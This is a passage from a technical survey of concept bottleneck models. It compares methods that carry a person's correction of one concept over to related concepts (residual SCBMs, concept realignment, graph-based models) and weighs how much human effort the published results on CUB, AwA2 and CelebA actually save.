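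In the tiger example, suppose "stripes" has a mean logit of −1 and a variance of 1, the residual has a mean of −0.5, and their covariance is 0.6. If the percentile rule sets the corrected logit to 3, a shift of 4, the residual's mean rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to 1.9, and the probability at the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.87. If the covariance were 0.05, the probability would rise only to 0.43, and the residual would still conflict with the person's answer.

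### Accuracy with missing concepts

The table gives percent label accuracy before any correction, with 20 residual variables. The extra loss in the last row simulates corrections during training.

| Model | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Hard CBM | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| SCBM | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Residual SCBM without the extra loss | 64.4 | 91.9 |
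| Residual SCBM | 68.2 | 91.8 |

Adding residual variables to the SCBM raised accuracy by 19 points on CUB-Incomplete and 23 on AwA2-Incomplete. On AwA2-Incomplete the residual SCBM also did far better than the linear classifier with true concepts, so it must use information that the nine concepts lack. Its lead over the network without concepts on CUB-Incomplete is less impressive than it looks, because that network had to distinguish 200 species using a layer of only 42 units, set to match the size of the bottleneck.

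These gains were measured before anyone corrected a concept, so they show the value of the extra variables but not of propagation. A CEM gains nearly as much without modelling any covariance.

When the researchers then supplied true concepts in random order, the residual SCBM's label accuracy on CUB-Incomplete rose above 90%, higher than the linear classifier's with the same concepts. It was more accurate than the CEM after a few corrections and slightly less accurate after many. Its concept predictions also improved more than the CEM's on both versions of CUB, though they got slightly worse at first on both versions of AwA2.

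Residual variables help less when the concept set is complete. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) predicts that enlarging the residual part will then only reduce performance, by an amount that depends on how much information leaks between residuals and concepts. Before correction, the residual SCBM was slightly more accurate than the SCBM on both complete datasets. But on the complete AwA2, it was still less accurate than the linear classifier after a person had supplied all 85 concepts. Those concepts are enough to identify every animal correctly, so the residuals must sometimes have outweighed the true values.

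### A loss for full correction

To prevent this, Marcou and colleagues add a loss that measures label errors after a simulated correction of every concept, adapted from the work of Espinosa Zarlenga:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_y\big(f(c, \hat r),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $c$ contains the true concept values, $\hat r$ is a draw of the residuals from their updated distribution, and $\ell_y$ is the usual label loss. This loss simulates correcting all of the concepts, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues simulate correcting a fifth of them. It encourages the label predictor to rely on the concepts wherever they are informative and to use the residuals for the remaining information.

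The loss mattered a great deal when the researchers increased the number of residual variables from 20 to 500 on CUB-Incomplete. Label accuracy hardly changed without it, however many of the 22 concepts they corrected, but adding it made the model respond to corrections about as well as it had with 20 residuals.

The model without the loss had the same kind of covariance matrix and the same conditioning formula. If its corrections had strongly updated the residuals, the label predictions should have changed too, even if the label predictor relied little on the concepts. The flat curve therefore suggests that corrections barely changed the residuals, or changed them in ways that did not affect the predicted label.

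Covariance is not necessary for a good response either. Espinosa Zarlenga used the full-correction loss, with a weight of 5, to train a CBM with 500 unannotated units that a correction leaves unchanged. On a version of CUB with 22 concepts, the model's label accuracy before correction was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Its area under the intervention curve was also larger. The two models used the concepts similarly: for each species, the five largest weights in their label predictors had an average of 4.3 entries in common, compared with 2.0 when the first model was trained without the loss.

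He also applied the loss to an ordinary network with no concept training, treating 22 of its units as concepts. The network began to respond to corrections, and the units came to track the concepts moderately well.

Given these results, the loss explains the residual SCBM's response to corrections better than propagation does. A direct test would be to train the residual SCBM with the loss but fix $\Sigma_{cr}$ at zero, so that concepts could still update each other but not the residuals. Marcou and colleagues did not include this comparison.

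### Why little may reach the residuals

Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that propagation to the residuals may be weak. Like two concepts, a concept and a residual can vary together across a dataset without depending on each other in a given image. The model may give striped animals both a high mean logit for "stripes" and a high mean for the residual. If the means account for the whole association, $\Sigma_{cr}(x)$ is close to zero, and confirming the tiger's stripes barely changes the residual.

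The problem is worse for residuals than for pairs of concepts. With two annotated concepts, the concept loss compares both predictions with the true values, so a positive covariance lowers the loss if the model tends to be wrong about both at once. A residual has no true value, so the model cannot learn from annotations that its errors about "stripes" and about the residual are correlated. Only the label losses can favour such a correlation, and training can often reach the same accuracy by adjusting the means and the label predictor instead. The penalty on the precision matrix also discourages direct links between concepts and residuals.

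Marcou and colleagues plotted the learned covariances between concepts and residuals for two AwA2-Incomplete images. The patterns differed between the two images and between residuals, so the model learns some dependence that varies with the image. The team proposes strengthening this dependence in future work. Adding 500 residuals to the 22 concepts also increases the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix from 253 to 136,503.

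### Keeping concept information out of the residuals

The tiger's residual needs an update only because it duplicates information about stripes, so another approach is to remove the duplication. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) found substantial overlap between concepts and residuals in standard models on five datasets, including CUB and CelebA. They trained models to minimise the mutual information between concepts and residuals, which made corrections effective again without reducing predictive accuracy.

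*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) has a similar aim for models that generate images. During training, the method changes a concept, keeps an unannotated vector fixed, and checks that the concept predictor detects the change in the result. This discourages the vector from encoding the known concepts, because the old value would then interfere with the new one. The method changes a concept by swapping its "present" and "absent" logits, so nobody has to choose the size of the new logit.

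A concept's own vector can also carry outdated information, because in a CEM even the vector that a correction selects is computed from the image that led to the error. *V-CEM* (2025) learns two normal distributions for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and trains the vectors it computes from images to lie near the matching distribution. After a correction, it can take the vector from the learned distribution instead of from the image.

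Marcou and colleagues want residuals that are neither independent of the concepts nor copies of them, because correcting a concept cannot update a residual that is independent of it. If a residual stands for an unannotated concept such as "hooves", it should change when a person reports that the animal has paws. A model that removes all dependence between residuals and concepts cannot make that inference. Keeping the dependence allows it, but the model must then learn how hooves relate to paws without any annotations for hooves.

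## Learning to revise the other concepts after a correction: concept realignment

A post-hoc SCBM learns a covariance matrix and uses a fixed formula to turn it into updates, but a network can also learn the updates directly. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a small network that takes a list of concept values with a person's corrections filled in and outputs revised values for the rest. They call this concept realignment. The method works on top of an existing CBM or CEM, and it needs no rule for turning a "yes" into a logit because the network receives the person's answer as a 0 or 1.

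Concept realignment is meant to save human effort. On CUB, a standard CBM needed an average of 13 corrections per image to raise label accuracy from about 68% to 90%, even though each correction settled a group of related concepts.

### The correction loop

The realignment module combines the revision network with a selection policy. For each image, the loop runs as follows:

1. The concept predictor computes a probability for every concept.
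2. The policy picks a concept for the person to check, by default the most uncertain one.
3. The person gives the true value, which replaces the prediction.
4. The revision network takes the whole list and outputs a new value for every concept.
5. The module puts the person's values back wherever the network has changed them.
6. The policy picks the next concept from the revised values, and the loop returns to step 3.

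When the person stops, the label predictor receives the latest revised list. Let $S_t$ be the set of concepts corrected after $t$ rounds, $\tilde{c}_t$ the list with those corrections filled in, and $v$ the network. The revised value of concept $i$ is

$$u_i(\tilde{c}_t) = \begin{cases} v_i(\tilde{c}_t) & \text{if } i \notin S_t, \\ \tilde{c}_{t,i} & \text{if } i \in S_t. \end{cases}$$

The table follows two rounds for a photograph of a bird, with invented numbers.

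| Stage | Yellow breast | Yellow belly | Hooked beak | Next to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | breast |
| Network input after "the breast is yellow" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Revised values | 1 | 0.88 | 0.31 | beak |
| Network input after "the beak is not hooked" | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Revised values | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | belly |

The second input contains the original 0.40 for the belly, not the revised 0.88. In the default version, the network always starts from the concept predictor's own output and the full set of corrections, so the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final values.

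### Training on simulated sessions

The network learns from the concept annotations that the CBM already needed. For each training image, the procedure simulates a whole session in which the policy picks concepts one by one and the annotations supply the answers, until no concept is left. The loss compares the revised values with the true ones $c$ at every stage:

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(u(\tilde{c}_t),\, c\big).$$

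Here $T$ is the number of corrections in the session and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true values. Corrected concepts already have their true values and add nothing to the loss. Few uncorrected concepts remain in the late stages, so the early stages, which matter most in practice, tend to contribute most of the loss.

The network learns from this loss how large each update should be. If the belly is yellow in seven of every eight training images that produce a certain input, the output with the lowest expected cross-entropy is 7/8. An SCBM's confidence region, by contrast, can make updates far too large. The number of corrected concepts in the simulated sessions ranges from none to all, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues always corrected a fifth of the concepts.

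A post-hoc module depends on the concept predictor's mistakes in the training data. Concept predictors usually make fewer mistakes on the images they were trained on than on new ones, so the module may have few examples of the errors that people will later correct. Singhi and colleagues use the loss on separate validation images to decide when to stop training, which limits overfitting but does not provide more mistakes to learn from.

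### What a learned mapping gives up

The revision network can learn relations that a covariance matrix cannot represent, such as the one-sided link between hooves and four legs or the mutual exclusion of ten wing colours. It is also small. The largest network that Singhi and colleagues considered has three hidden layers, each with twice as many units as there are concepts, or about 150,000 weights for the 112 concepts of CUB. A per-image SCBM needs about 3 million weights for its covariance layer alone.

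A drawback of a realignment module is that users cannot read the learned relations from a table, as they can with a global SCBM. They have to try corrections and see what changes.

The revisions can also contradict each other. Suppose the network gives "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" a probability of 0.40 each, raises the belly to 0.875 when a person confirms the breast, and raises the breast to 0.70 when a person confirms the belly. The probability that both are yellow is then 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35 according to the first revision and 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 according to the second, and no joint distribution allows both. The loss discourages such contradictions only indirectly, by rewarding accurate values at each stage. The network also outputs a separate probability for each concept, so it can give two exclusive concepts 0.5 each but cannot express that exactly one is present.

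A more basic limit is that the network's only information about the image is the predicted concepts. If a photograph in evening light and a sharp photograph of an odd-looking bird produce the same predictions, the same correction has the same effect on both, whereas a per-image SCBM could give them different covariances. The realignment network still has an advantage over the ECBM's global energy, which learns associations across the whole dataset without any information from the image. Because the network receives the predictions, it can learn how much a correction adds to them.

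It also loses the prediction that the person replaced. After a birdwatcher confirms a yellow breast, the network's input is the same whether the model had given yellow a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. But 0.05 would be a large mistake, which suggests that the model's other colour predictions for the photograph are unreliable too.

### Results with trained models

Singhi and colleagues first added realignment modules to trained, frozen models. They used CUB with its concepts in 28 groups, AwA2 with 85 single concepts, and CelebA with 8 attributes. They simulated a person who always answered correctly, and used the uncertainty-based policy to choose concepts both with and without realignment. The table gives the approximate number of corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed to reach four targets.

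| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept loss cut from 0.6 to 0.06 | 23 | 11 |
| CUB, 93.9% label accuracy (the level after full correction) | 24 | 16 |
| AwA2, concept loss cut from 0.17 to 0.017 | more than 60 | 16 |
| AwA2, 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |

The paper's headline saving of over 70% is for concept loss on AwA2. For label accuracy, the savings in the table are a third on CUB and a little more on AwA2. In one of the paper's examples, the model at first misclassified a crested auklet, a seabird, as a parakeet auklet. It took 4 corrections to get the right species with realignment and 10 without.

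The next table gives the area under the intervention curves for four kinds of model, without and then with realignment. These areas are plain sums over the points of a curve, so they are comparable only within a column. A lower area is better for concept loss, and a higher area is better for label accuracy.

| Model | CUB, concept loss | CelebA, concept loss | AwA2, concept loss | CUB, accuracy | CelebA, accuracy | AwA2, accuracy |
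|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 6.71 → 3.15 | 1.59 → 1.52 | 4.26 → 1.13 | 2460.8 → 2510.9 | 280.7 → 284.3 | 8364.0 → 8397.6 |
| Independent CBM | 6.71 → 3.15 | 1.59 → 1.52 | 4.26 → 1.13 | 2653.4 → 2678.3 | 280.2 → 282.1 | 8403.4 → 8437.0 |
| Joint CBM | 5.93 → 3.67 | 3.06 → 1.76 | 4.77 → 1.48 | 2580.3 → 2609.0 | 273.1 → 273.9 | 8276.4 → 8327.4 |
| CEM | 5.99 → 3.20 | 1.61 → 1.46 | 4.90 → 1.69 | 2521.4 → 2558.4 | 396.3 → 400.1 | 8429.3 → 8433.9 |

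Realignment improved all 24 results, and the improvement in concept loss also held across random seeds. The gains in label accuracy are modest, partly because the accuracy curves are flat for much of their length. For the sequential CBM on CUB, the difference of 50.1 averages about 1.7 percentage points at each point on the curve.

Training the label predictor on true concepts instead of predicted ones helped the sequential CBM more than realignment did. This change is the only difference between the sequential and independent CBMs, which share a concept predictor and therefore have identical concept losses. On CUB, the independent CBM's area without realignment was 192.6 higher than the sequential CBM's, almost four times the gain from realignment. For a model that people are expected to correct, training the label predictor on true concepts is therefore the better first step. Realignment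 is worth considering after that, since it still helped the independent CBM.

The large reductions in concept loss should also be interpreted with caution. Cross-entropy falls whenever a probability moves closer to the true label, even if it stays on the wrong side of 0.5. If a concept is present and the network raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.40, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.9, but the model would still classify the concept as absent. The training loss also includes the stage before any correction, so the network learns to fix badly calibrated probabilities in general, and some of the improvement may have little to do with the person's corrections.

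The joint CBM on CelebA looks like a case of this. Realignment cut its concept loss by over 40%, from almost twice that of the sequential CBM to nearly the same level, but hardly changed its label accuracy. A likely explanation is that joint training had distorted the concept probabilities to help predict the label, and the realignment network, which learns only from concept annotations, undid the distortion. A comparison with a recalibrated CBM would show how much of the gain comes from propagation.

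### Why CelebA gained little

For the sequential CBM on CelebA, realignment reduced the area for concept loss by only 4%, compared with 53% on CUB and 73% on AwA2. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of concepts and their noisy annotations. Label accuracy also stayed below 38% even after a person had corrected every concept, which they take to mean that the concepts contain too little information about the label. This is odd, because they describe the 256 classes as the combinations of the 8 attributes, so the 8 true values should identify the class. Either the classes depended on something that the model's concepts left out, or the label predictor used the concepts poorly.

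Concept loss does not involve the label, so too little information about the label cannot explain why it improved so little. The type of annotation probably matters more. In CUB and AwA2, all images of a class share one set of concept values. AwA2 has only 50 such sets, so a few answers can narrow the animal down to one or two classes, and a network that has learned the sets can fill in most of the remaining concepts. Face attributes do not come in fixed sets, so knowing that a person is smiling does little to predict their hair, and with only 8 attributes there are few others for a correction to update. The researchers made this worse by choosing the most balanced attributes rather than the most closely related ones.

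### Joint training with an intervention-aware model

The module can also be trained together with the concept model. For this, Singhi and colleagues chose the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), an existing extension of the CEM that simulates sequences of corrections during training. IntCEM's objective combines a label loss, a concept loss, and a loss that trains the model to pick the most informative concept to correct next.

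In the joint version, the label predictor receives the revised concepts $\kappa_T = u(\tilde{c}_T)$ after $T$ simulated corrections. The concept loss becomes

$$L_{\text{conc}}^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{2}\left( L_{\text{conc}}(\hat{c}, c) + \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\kappa_0, c) + \gamma^T\, \mathrm{CE}(\kappa_T, c)}{1 + \gamma^T} \right).$$

The term $L_{\text{conc}}(\hat{c}, c)$ trains the original concept predictor. The fraction trains the revision network, both before any correction ($\kappa_0$) and after the last one. The constant $\gamma$ is at least 1. When it is above 1, the values after correction count for more than those before, and their share grows with the number of corrections. If $\gamma$ were 1.1, the values after 10 corrections would carry 72% of the weight in the fraction. The label loss weighs predictions before and after correction in the same way.

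On CUB, cutting the IntCEM's concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1 took 20 corrections without realignment and 11 with it. Realignment also improved label accuracy, but by less. It helped both when trained jointly with the IntCEM and when added as a post-hoc module to a trained one, so people who already have an IntCEM can benefit without retraining it.

The gain over the IntCEM is evidence that propagation has a benefit of its own. The CEM is trained with random simulated corrections so that its label predictor responds well to a true value, and the IntCEM takes this further, but neither model changes the other concepts after a correction. An IntCEM with realignment does change them, so comparing it with the plain IntCEM tests the effect of propagation more cleanly than the comparisons between whole architectures in the work on ECBMs and autoregressive models.

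### Choosing the next concept from revised values

The paper's most informative further experiment tests whether realignment helps by improving the concepts or by improving the choice of which to correct. Singhi and colleagues passed the revised concepts to the label predictor but ranked concepts by their original uncertainty, so realignment could not change the order of correction. On CUB, this version beat the CBM without realignment, and the version that ranked concepts by their revised values did much better still.

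Most of the gain in label accuracy therefore comes from not asking people about concepts the network can already infer. In the bird example, the revised belly value of 0.88 helps the label predictor a little, but it helps more that the person can check the beak next instead of the belly. A correction tool that added realignment but kept its old question order would lose much of the benefit.

This also makes the policy depend on the network's confidence. If the network moves a concept to the wrong value and gives it a probability of 0.98, the policy puts that concept near the end of the list, and a person who stops early never checks it.

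The correction policy used in training also matters. When the researchers tested modules with corrections in random order, a module trained on random sequences clearly beat one trained on sequences ordered by uncertainty. The module learns from the sets of corrections its training policy produces, and the uncertainty-based policy produces sets made up mostly of concepts the model was unsure about. In practice, many people will follow neither policy. A birdwatcher who looks down the list and fixes the mistakes they notice will only make corrections that contradict the model, and will tacitly accept the predictions they leave alone. Singhi and colleagues did not simulate this kind of user.

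The order of corrections can matter even when fixed rules carry them forward. *TRACE*, the brain tumour system that responded badly to corrections in random order, improved in all five test splits when concepts were corrected in a ranked order. In the two splits with the weakest starting results, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 14 and 26 points.

### Simple networks and original predictions

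Singhi and colleagues also compared two kinds of revision network. The default is a feedforward network, which receives only the current list. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can use the history of corrections. They ran each kind on the concept predictor's original values and, separately, on the network's own previous revisions, with the person's answers filled in both times.

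The feedforward network with original values worked best on CUB, and the LSTM's memory brought little benefit. This is mildly surprising, because an LSTM that starts from the uncorrected predictions could store how wrong each one was, which the feedforward network cannot. Perhaps the other predictions already contain most of this information, or the LSTM is harder to train.

Giving the network the original predictions each time works better than giving it revised ones. A revised belly value of 0.88 already includes the effect of the yellow breast, so a network that receives it together with the correction has to learn not to count the correction twice. Any error in one revision also carries over into the next.

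### Comparisons and later designs

Singhi and colleagues write that realignment is simpler than the ECBM, which appeared at about the same time, and performs better. The claim about simplicity is fair, but they report no experiment comparing the two. The published results are also hard to compare, because Xu and colleagues measured the ECBM's concept accuracy under correction, not its concept loss. The claim about performance has some indirect support, since realignment raised the label accuracy of every model it was added to, while the ECBM's label accuracy under correction was lower than an ordinary CBM's. Marcou and colleagues cite realignment as evidence that ignoring concept dependence wastes corrections, but they did not include it in their experiments.

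*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) replaces the general-purpose network with a learned graph of related concepts. Each concept's value depends on those of its neighbours, so a correction spreads along the links. With the uncertainty-based policy, adding the graph made corrections more effective on CUB and on chest x-rays. It also helped in models that learned without concept annotations.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) starts from a given graph and blocks every connection in the network that the graph does not allow. Users can choose a standard correction, which changes only the label, or one that propagates. To propagate a correction, the method works backwards from the person's answer to find matching activations in the layer before the concepts, then runs the network forward again to update the other concepts. It makes the probabilities add up to 1 within each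 group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as wing colours.

The model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) arranges concepts as parents and children and passes a correction from a parent to its descendants. Unlike the realignment network, it lets a person forbid a link before training if they think one concept should not influence another.

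All of these methods spread a correction from one concept to others in the same image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) instead stores corrections in a memory and reuses them on similar images.

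## How much human effort the published gains represent

The savings in the previous sections are measured in corrections by a simulated person, mostly on data where concepts are unusually strongly correlated. Whether a birdwatcher or a doctor would save as much work depends on those data, the models used for comparison, and how long each correction takes.

### How the studies differ

The table compares five studies from 2024 to 2026. "Per class" means that all images of a class share one set of concept values.

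| Study | Datasets and concept labels | Order of correction | Single or grouped | Comparison models | Models trained with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CUB, AwA2 (per class); CelebA (per image) | rising share of concepts | grouped on CUB, otherwise single | CBM, CEM | CEM |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | CUB (per class); CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (per image, by CLIP); synthetic (per example) | uncertainty, also random | single | hard CBM, CEM, autoregressive | none |
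| Singhi and colleagues | CUB, AwA2 (per class); CelebA (per image) | uncertainty, also random | grouped on CUB, otherwise single | the same CBM, CEM or IntCEM without realignment | CEM, IntCEM, realignment network |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | CUB (per class) | uncertainty, also random | single | hard CBM, SCBM | one version of the post-hoc SCBM |
| Marcou and colleagues | CUB, AwA2, each complete and reduced (per class) | random | single | hard CBM, CEM, SCBM | CEM, residual SCBM |

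None of these studies compares the ECBM or realignment with another model that propagates corrections in its main experiments. Studies have compared the SCBM with the autoregressive model and with models derived from the SCBM. It is therefore unclear which of the main designs saves the most corrections.

The last column complicates even the existing comparisons. Marcou and colleagues, for example, trained the CEM and their own model with corrections, but not the SCBM. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an SCBM could also be trained this way and might then respond better. A fair test would give every model the same image network, selection policy and training with corrections.

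The order of questions alone can matter more than propagation. In Hoffmann and colleagues' CUB results, asking a standard CBM's questions in order of uncertainty instead of at random improved the label accuracy curve about twice as much as switching to a per-image SCBM while keeping the order random. For someone with an ordinary CBM, changing the order of questions is therefore a better first step than changing the model.

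### What species-level labels do to the results

All five studies use CUB with one set of 112 concept values per species. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier given the true values identifies the species every time. Telling 200 species apart takes at most $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, which 8 yes/no concepts could hold if they were independent and evenly split. The 85 concepts of AwA2 hold at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits for its 50 classes. Nearly all the concepts in both datasets are therefore redundant, which is ideal for propagation.

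Let $c^{(s)}$ be the fixed concept values of species $s$. The joint distribution that propagation needs is then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}\big[c = c^{(s)}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ordinary species classifier supplies $p(s \mid x)$, and a table with 200 rows supplies the rest. A correction rules out every species that disagrees with it.

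Suppose the classifier gives three similar warblers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two have striped wings. If a person confirms striped wings, the first species drops out and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of every other concept then follows from the table. This method needs no chain, energy function or covariance matrix, so it is an obvious baseline for CUB and AwA2, but the main comparisons in the five studies leave it out. Without this baseline, good results on CUB may show only that a model has learned to tell species apart, not that it has learned how the breast and belly of one bird are related.

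Species-level labels also give the simulated person knowledge that a real one may lack. They include the colour of a bird's belly even if the photograph shows only its back, and they give a young bird the usual markings of its species even if it has not grown them yet. A person working from the photograph would have to skip questions about these features or answer from knowledge of the species, and someone who knows the species could enter that directly.

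### What happens with labels for each example

The gains have mostly been smaller on data where every example has its own concept labels. The autoregressive model improved concept predictions much less on hospital records than on CUB, and the ECBM and realignment improved them much less on CelebA than on CUB. The type of label may not be the only reason, because the hospital records and CelebA also have far fewer concepts than CUB, and so less redundancy to exploit.

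In the CIFAR experiments of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the SCBM clearly beat the other models even though each image had its own concept labels. But those labels came from CLIP, which represents an image as a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each concept's text. Concepts with similar wording have similar lists, so their labels will tend to agree whether or not the image shows both. An SCBM can exploit this agreement, which may have little to do with what a person would see. The simulated person also gives CLIP's answers, whereas a human looking at one of these photographs, originally only 32 by 32 pixels, would often disagree or be unable to tell.

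Their synthetic data also have separate labels for each example, but the labels are highly redundant by design. The researchers generated the logits of 100 concepts from 10 hidden factors plus a little independent noise. The hidden factors account for about 95% of a typical logit's variance under their formula. The SCBM's success on these data shows that it can find strong dependence when it exists, but doesn't show how common such dependence is.

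Chest x-rays are closer to a realistic use, since findings vary from patient to patient. The learned graph in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* made corrections more effective on these images, so the gains from propagation don't come only from class-level labels.

Researchers could run a cleaner test on CUB itself by training the same models once on its original annotations, which describe each photograph separately, and once on the species-level version. Annotators' mistakes would add some noise, but the images, species and concepts would stay the same.

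### Why label accuracy gains less than concept accuracy

A label predictor can often give the right label despite mistakes in redundant concepts. Suppose it outputs "yellow warbler" whenever at least three of five body parts are predicted to be yellow. If the model correctly predicts four yellow parts and misses the fifth, propagating a correction to the fifth improves the concepts but not the label, which is already right. Redundancy can also help, because if the model predicts only one yellow part and a person corrects a second, propagating that correction to a third changes the label.

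Concept mistakes often leave the label correct. In Xu and colleagues' results on CUB, the CBM predicted the right species for 75.9% of images but got all 112 concepts right for only 36.4%. So at least 39.5% of images had the right species but at least one wrong concept. These are more than 60% of the images with a concept error, and correcting their concepts cannot improve label accuracy.

Some of the gap between the concept and label gains comes from comparing different measures. Singhi and colleagues report loss for concepts, which halved on CUB, and accuracy for labels, where the area under the curve rose by only 2%. Label accuracy had limited room to rise, though. For the sequential CBM, it averaged about 85% along the curve and reached only 93.9% with full correction. Realignment covered roughly a fifth of the distance between those two figures, which is a larger gain than 2% but still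 much smaller than the improvement in concept loss.

The gap between concept and label gains can disappear when both are measured by accuracy. In Hoffmann and colleagues' CUB results, with concepts corrected in order of uncertainty, the SCBM with a global matrix raised the area under the concept accuracy curve from 0.983 to 0.987 and the area under the label accuracy curve from 0.955 to 0.967. Each gain removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

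Label accuracy can also lag behind concept accuracy because the concepts carry too little information about the label. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected CIFAR-10 concepts in random order, the SCBM's concept accuracy rose over the first few corrections without a matching rise in label accuracy. They attribute this to noise in CLIP's concept labels. A large gain in concept accuracy measured against such labels may be of little value to a user.

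### The same model in different studies

The SCBM's label accuracy on CUB before correction ranges from 65.5% to 71.3%. The table separates the effect of the study from that of the covariance matrix.

| Study | SCBM version | Hard CBM | SCBM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | global | 67.7 | 68.2 | +0.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | global | 67.4 | 65.5 | −1.9 |
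| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | per image | 67.7 | 69.9 | +2.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | per image | 67.4 | 68.6 | +1.2 |
| Marcou and colleagues | per image | 69.6 | 71.3 | +1.7 |

The per-image version's lead over a hard CBM is fairly steady, at 1 to 2 points, although its own accuracy varies by almost 3 points. The global SCBM's result is less reliable, since it beat the hard CBM in one study and lost to it in another. The two studies share three researchers and the same type of image network, ResNet-18, but their training settings differed, and one used ten random seeds while the other used three. The global SCBM's drop of 2.7 points is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

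Other models vary even more. The CEM reached 69.6% on CUB in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments and 79.6% in Xu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues used a much larger image network, ResNet-101, and larger images, which probably explains most of the difference. The autoregressive model reached 81.7% in its original study but 69.2% in the comparison with the SCBM.

The quality of the concept predictor affects how much human effort propagation appears to save. A weak predictor makes more mistakes, which leaves more for both the person and the propagation to correct. The sequential CBM that Singhi and colleagues used on CUB started at about 68%, and with a stronger image network it might have started 10 points higher before anyone corrected a concept. Savings measured with a weak predictor may therefore shrink with a better one. Researchers could check this by repeating one experiment with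 several image networks.

### From corrections to effort

A "correction" in these experiments is a question that the simulated person answers. On CUB, about 95% of the concept predictions are already right, so the answer often just confirms a prediction. An uncertainty-based policy finds mistakes faster, but much of the work is still checking predictions that turn out to be right. Singhi and colleagues note that an expert has to compare each prediction with the image, which makes corrections hard to do in parallel.

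The number of corrections also depends on whether each one covers a single concept or a group. CUB's 112 concepts form 28 groups, so correcting a group sets four concepts on average, but choosing a wing colour from a list probably takes longer than answering yes or no. The 16 grouped corrections that a realigned CBM needed to match the accuracy of full correction are therefore not comparable with 16 single corrections to an SCBM.

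Without an image model, a well-designed series of yes/no questions, like the key in a field guide, needs at least 6 answers to tell 50 animals apart. In practice it needs somewhat more, because real attributes do not split the animals evenly. On AwA2, the realigned CBM started at about 90% label accuracy and still needed 12 answers to reach 98%. The policy picks concepts whose predictions are uncertain, which are not necessarily the ones that best separate the remaining animals. Choosing questions by how much they narrow down the label might save more answers than propagation does.

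Propagation also creates a new task, because a careful user will want to check what the model has changed. Suppose a standard model needs $n_0$ answers and a propagating one needs $n_1$, each answer takes time $q$, and the user reviews $m$ changed predictions that take time $r$ each. Propagation saves time only if

$$m\,r < (n_0 - n_1)\,q.$$

Realignment reduced the number of answers on CUB from 24 to 16. If reviewing a changed prediction takes a quarter as long as answering a question, the 8 answers saved would have taken as long as 32 reviews, or two for each of the 16 corrections. If a person had to review three changes after each correction, the propagating model would take longer than the standard one.

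The number of changes to review depends on what the software shows. A correction can shift the probability of every related concept, and nobody would want to review dozens of small shifts. If the software listed only the concepts that switched between "present" and "absent", the list would usually be short, since a typical CUB photograph starts with only five or six wrong concepts. But smaller shifts can also change the label, and the user would not see them. Reviewing the list only after the last correction would save time, but a bad update could influence the choice of questions before then.

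The published curves show only the net change in concept accuracy after a correction. A correction that fixes three other concepts and breaks one improves accuracy by the same amount as a correction that fixes two and breaks none, but only the first leaves the user with a broken concept to find. Researchers could use their existing data to report the numbers of fixed and broken concepts separately.

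All five studies measure effort by the number of corrections rather than the time spent, and they simulate a person who never tires, misreads a concept or accepts a wrong update. An experiment with real users could show everyone the same images and initial predictions, with propagation turned on for half of them. It would need to record the time per image, the mistakes left in the concepts and the label, and how often people overlooked a prediction that propagation had made worse.

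## How spurious correlations and wrong corrections spread errors

Propagating a correction helps only if the concepts are correlated in use as they were in training and the person's correction is right. The experiments described so far nearly always meet both conditions, because the test images come from the same dataset as the training images and the corrections come from the annotations.

Either condition can fail. Suppose a model learned from emergency-department x-rays, where most patients with a chest drain (a tube that lets trapped air out) also had a collapsed lung. On a recovery ward, many patients still have the drain after the lung has expanded again. If a radiologist there correctly confirms the drain, the model would raise its probability of a collapsed lung, often wrongly. In a standard CBM, the same correction would not change that probability.

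### When an update reduces the loss

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the concepts where people use the model, and $q$ the model's distribution. The log loss for concept $c_j$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its true value. For one image $x$, its expected value before any correction is

$$H(c_j \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(c_j \mid x)\big).$$

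The entropy $H$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the extra loss from using $q$ when the truth is $p$, and it is zero only if the two agree. Once a person supplies the true value of $c_i$, both terms depend on that value too. Subtracting the new expected loss from the old one gives the expected gain:
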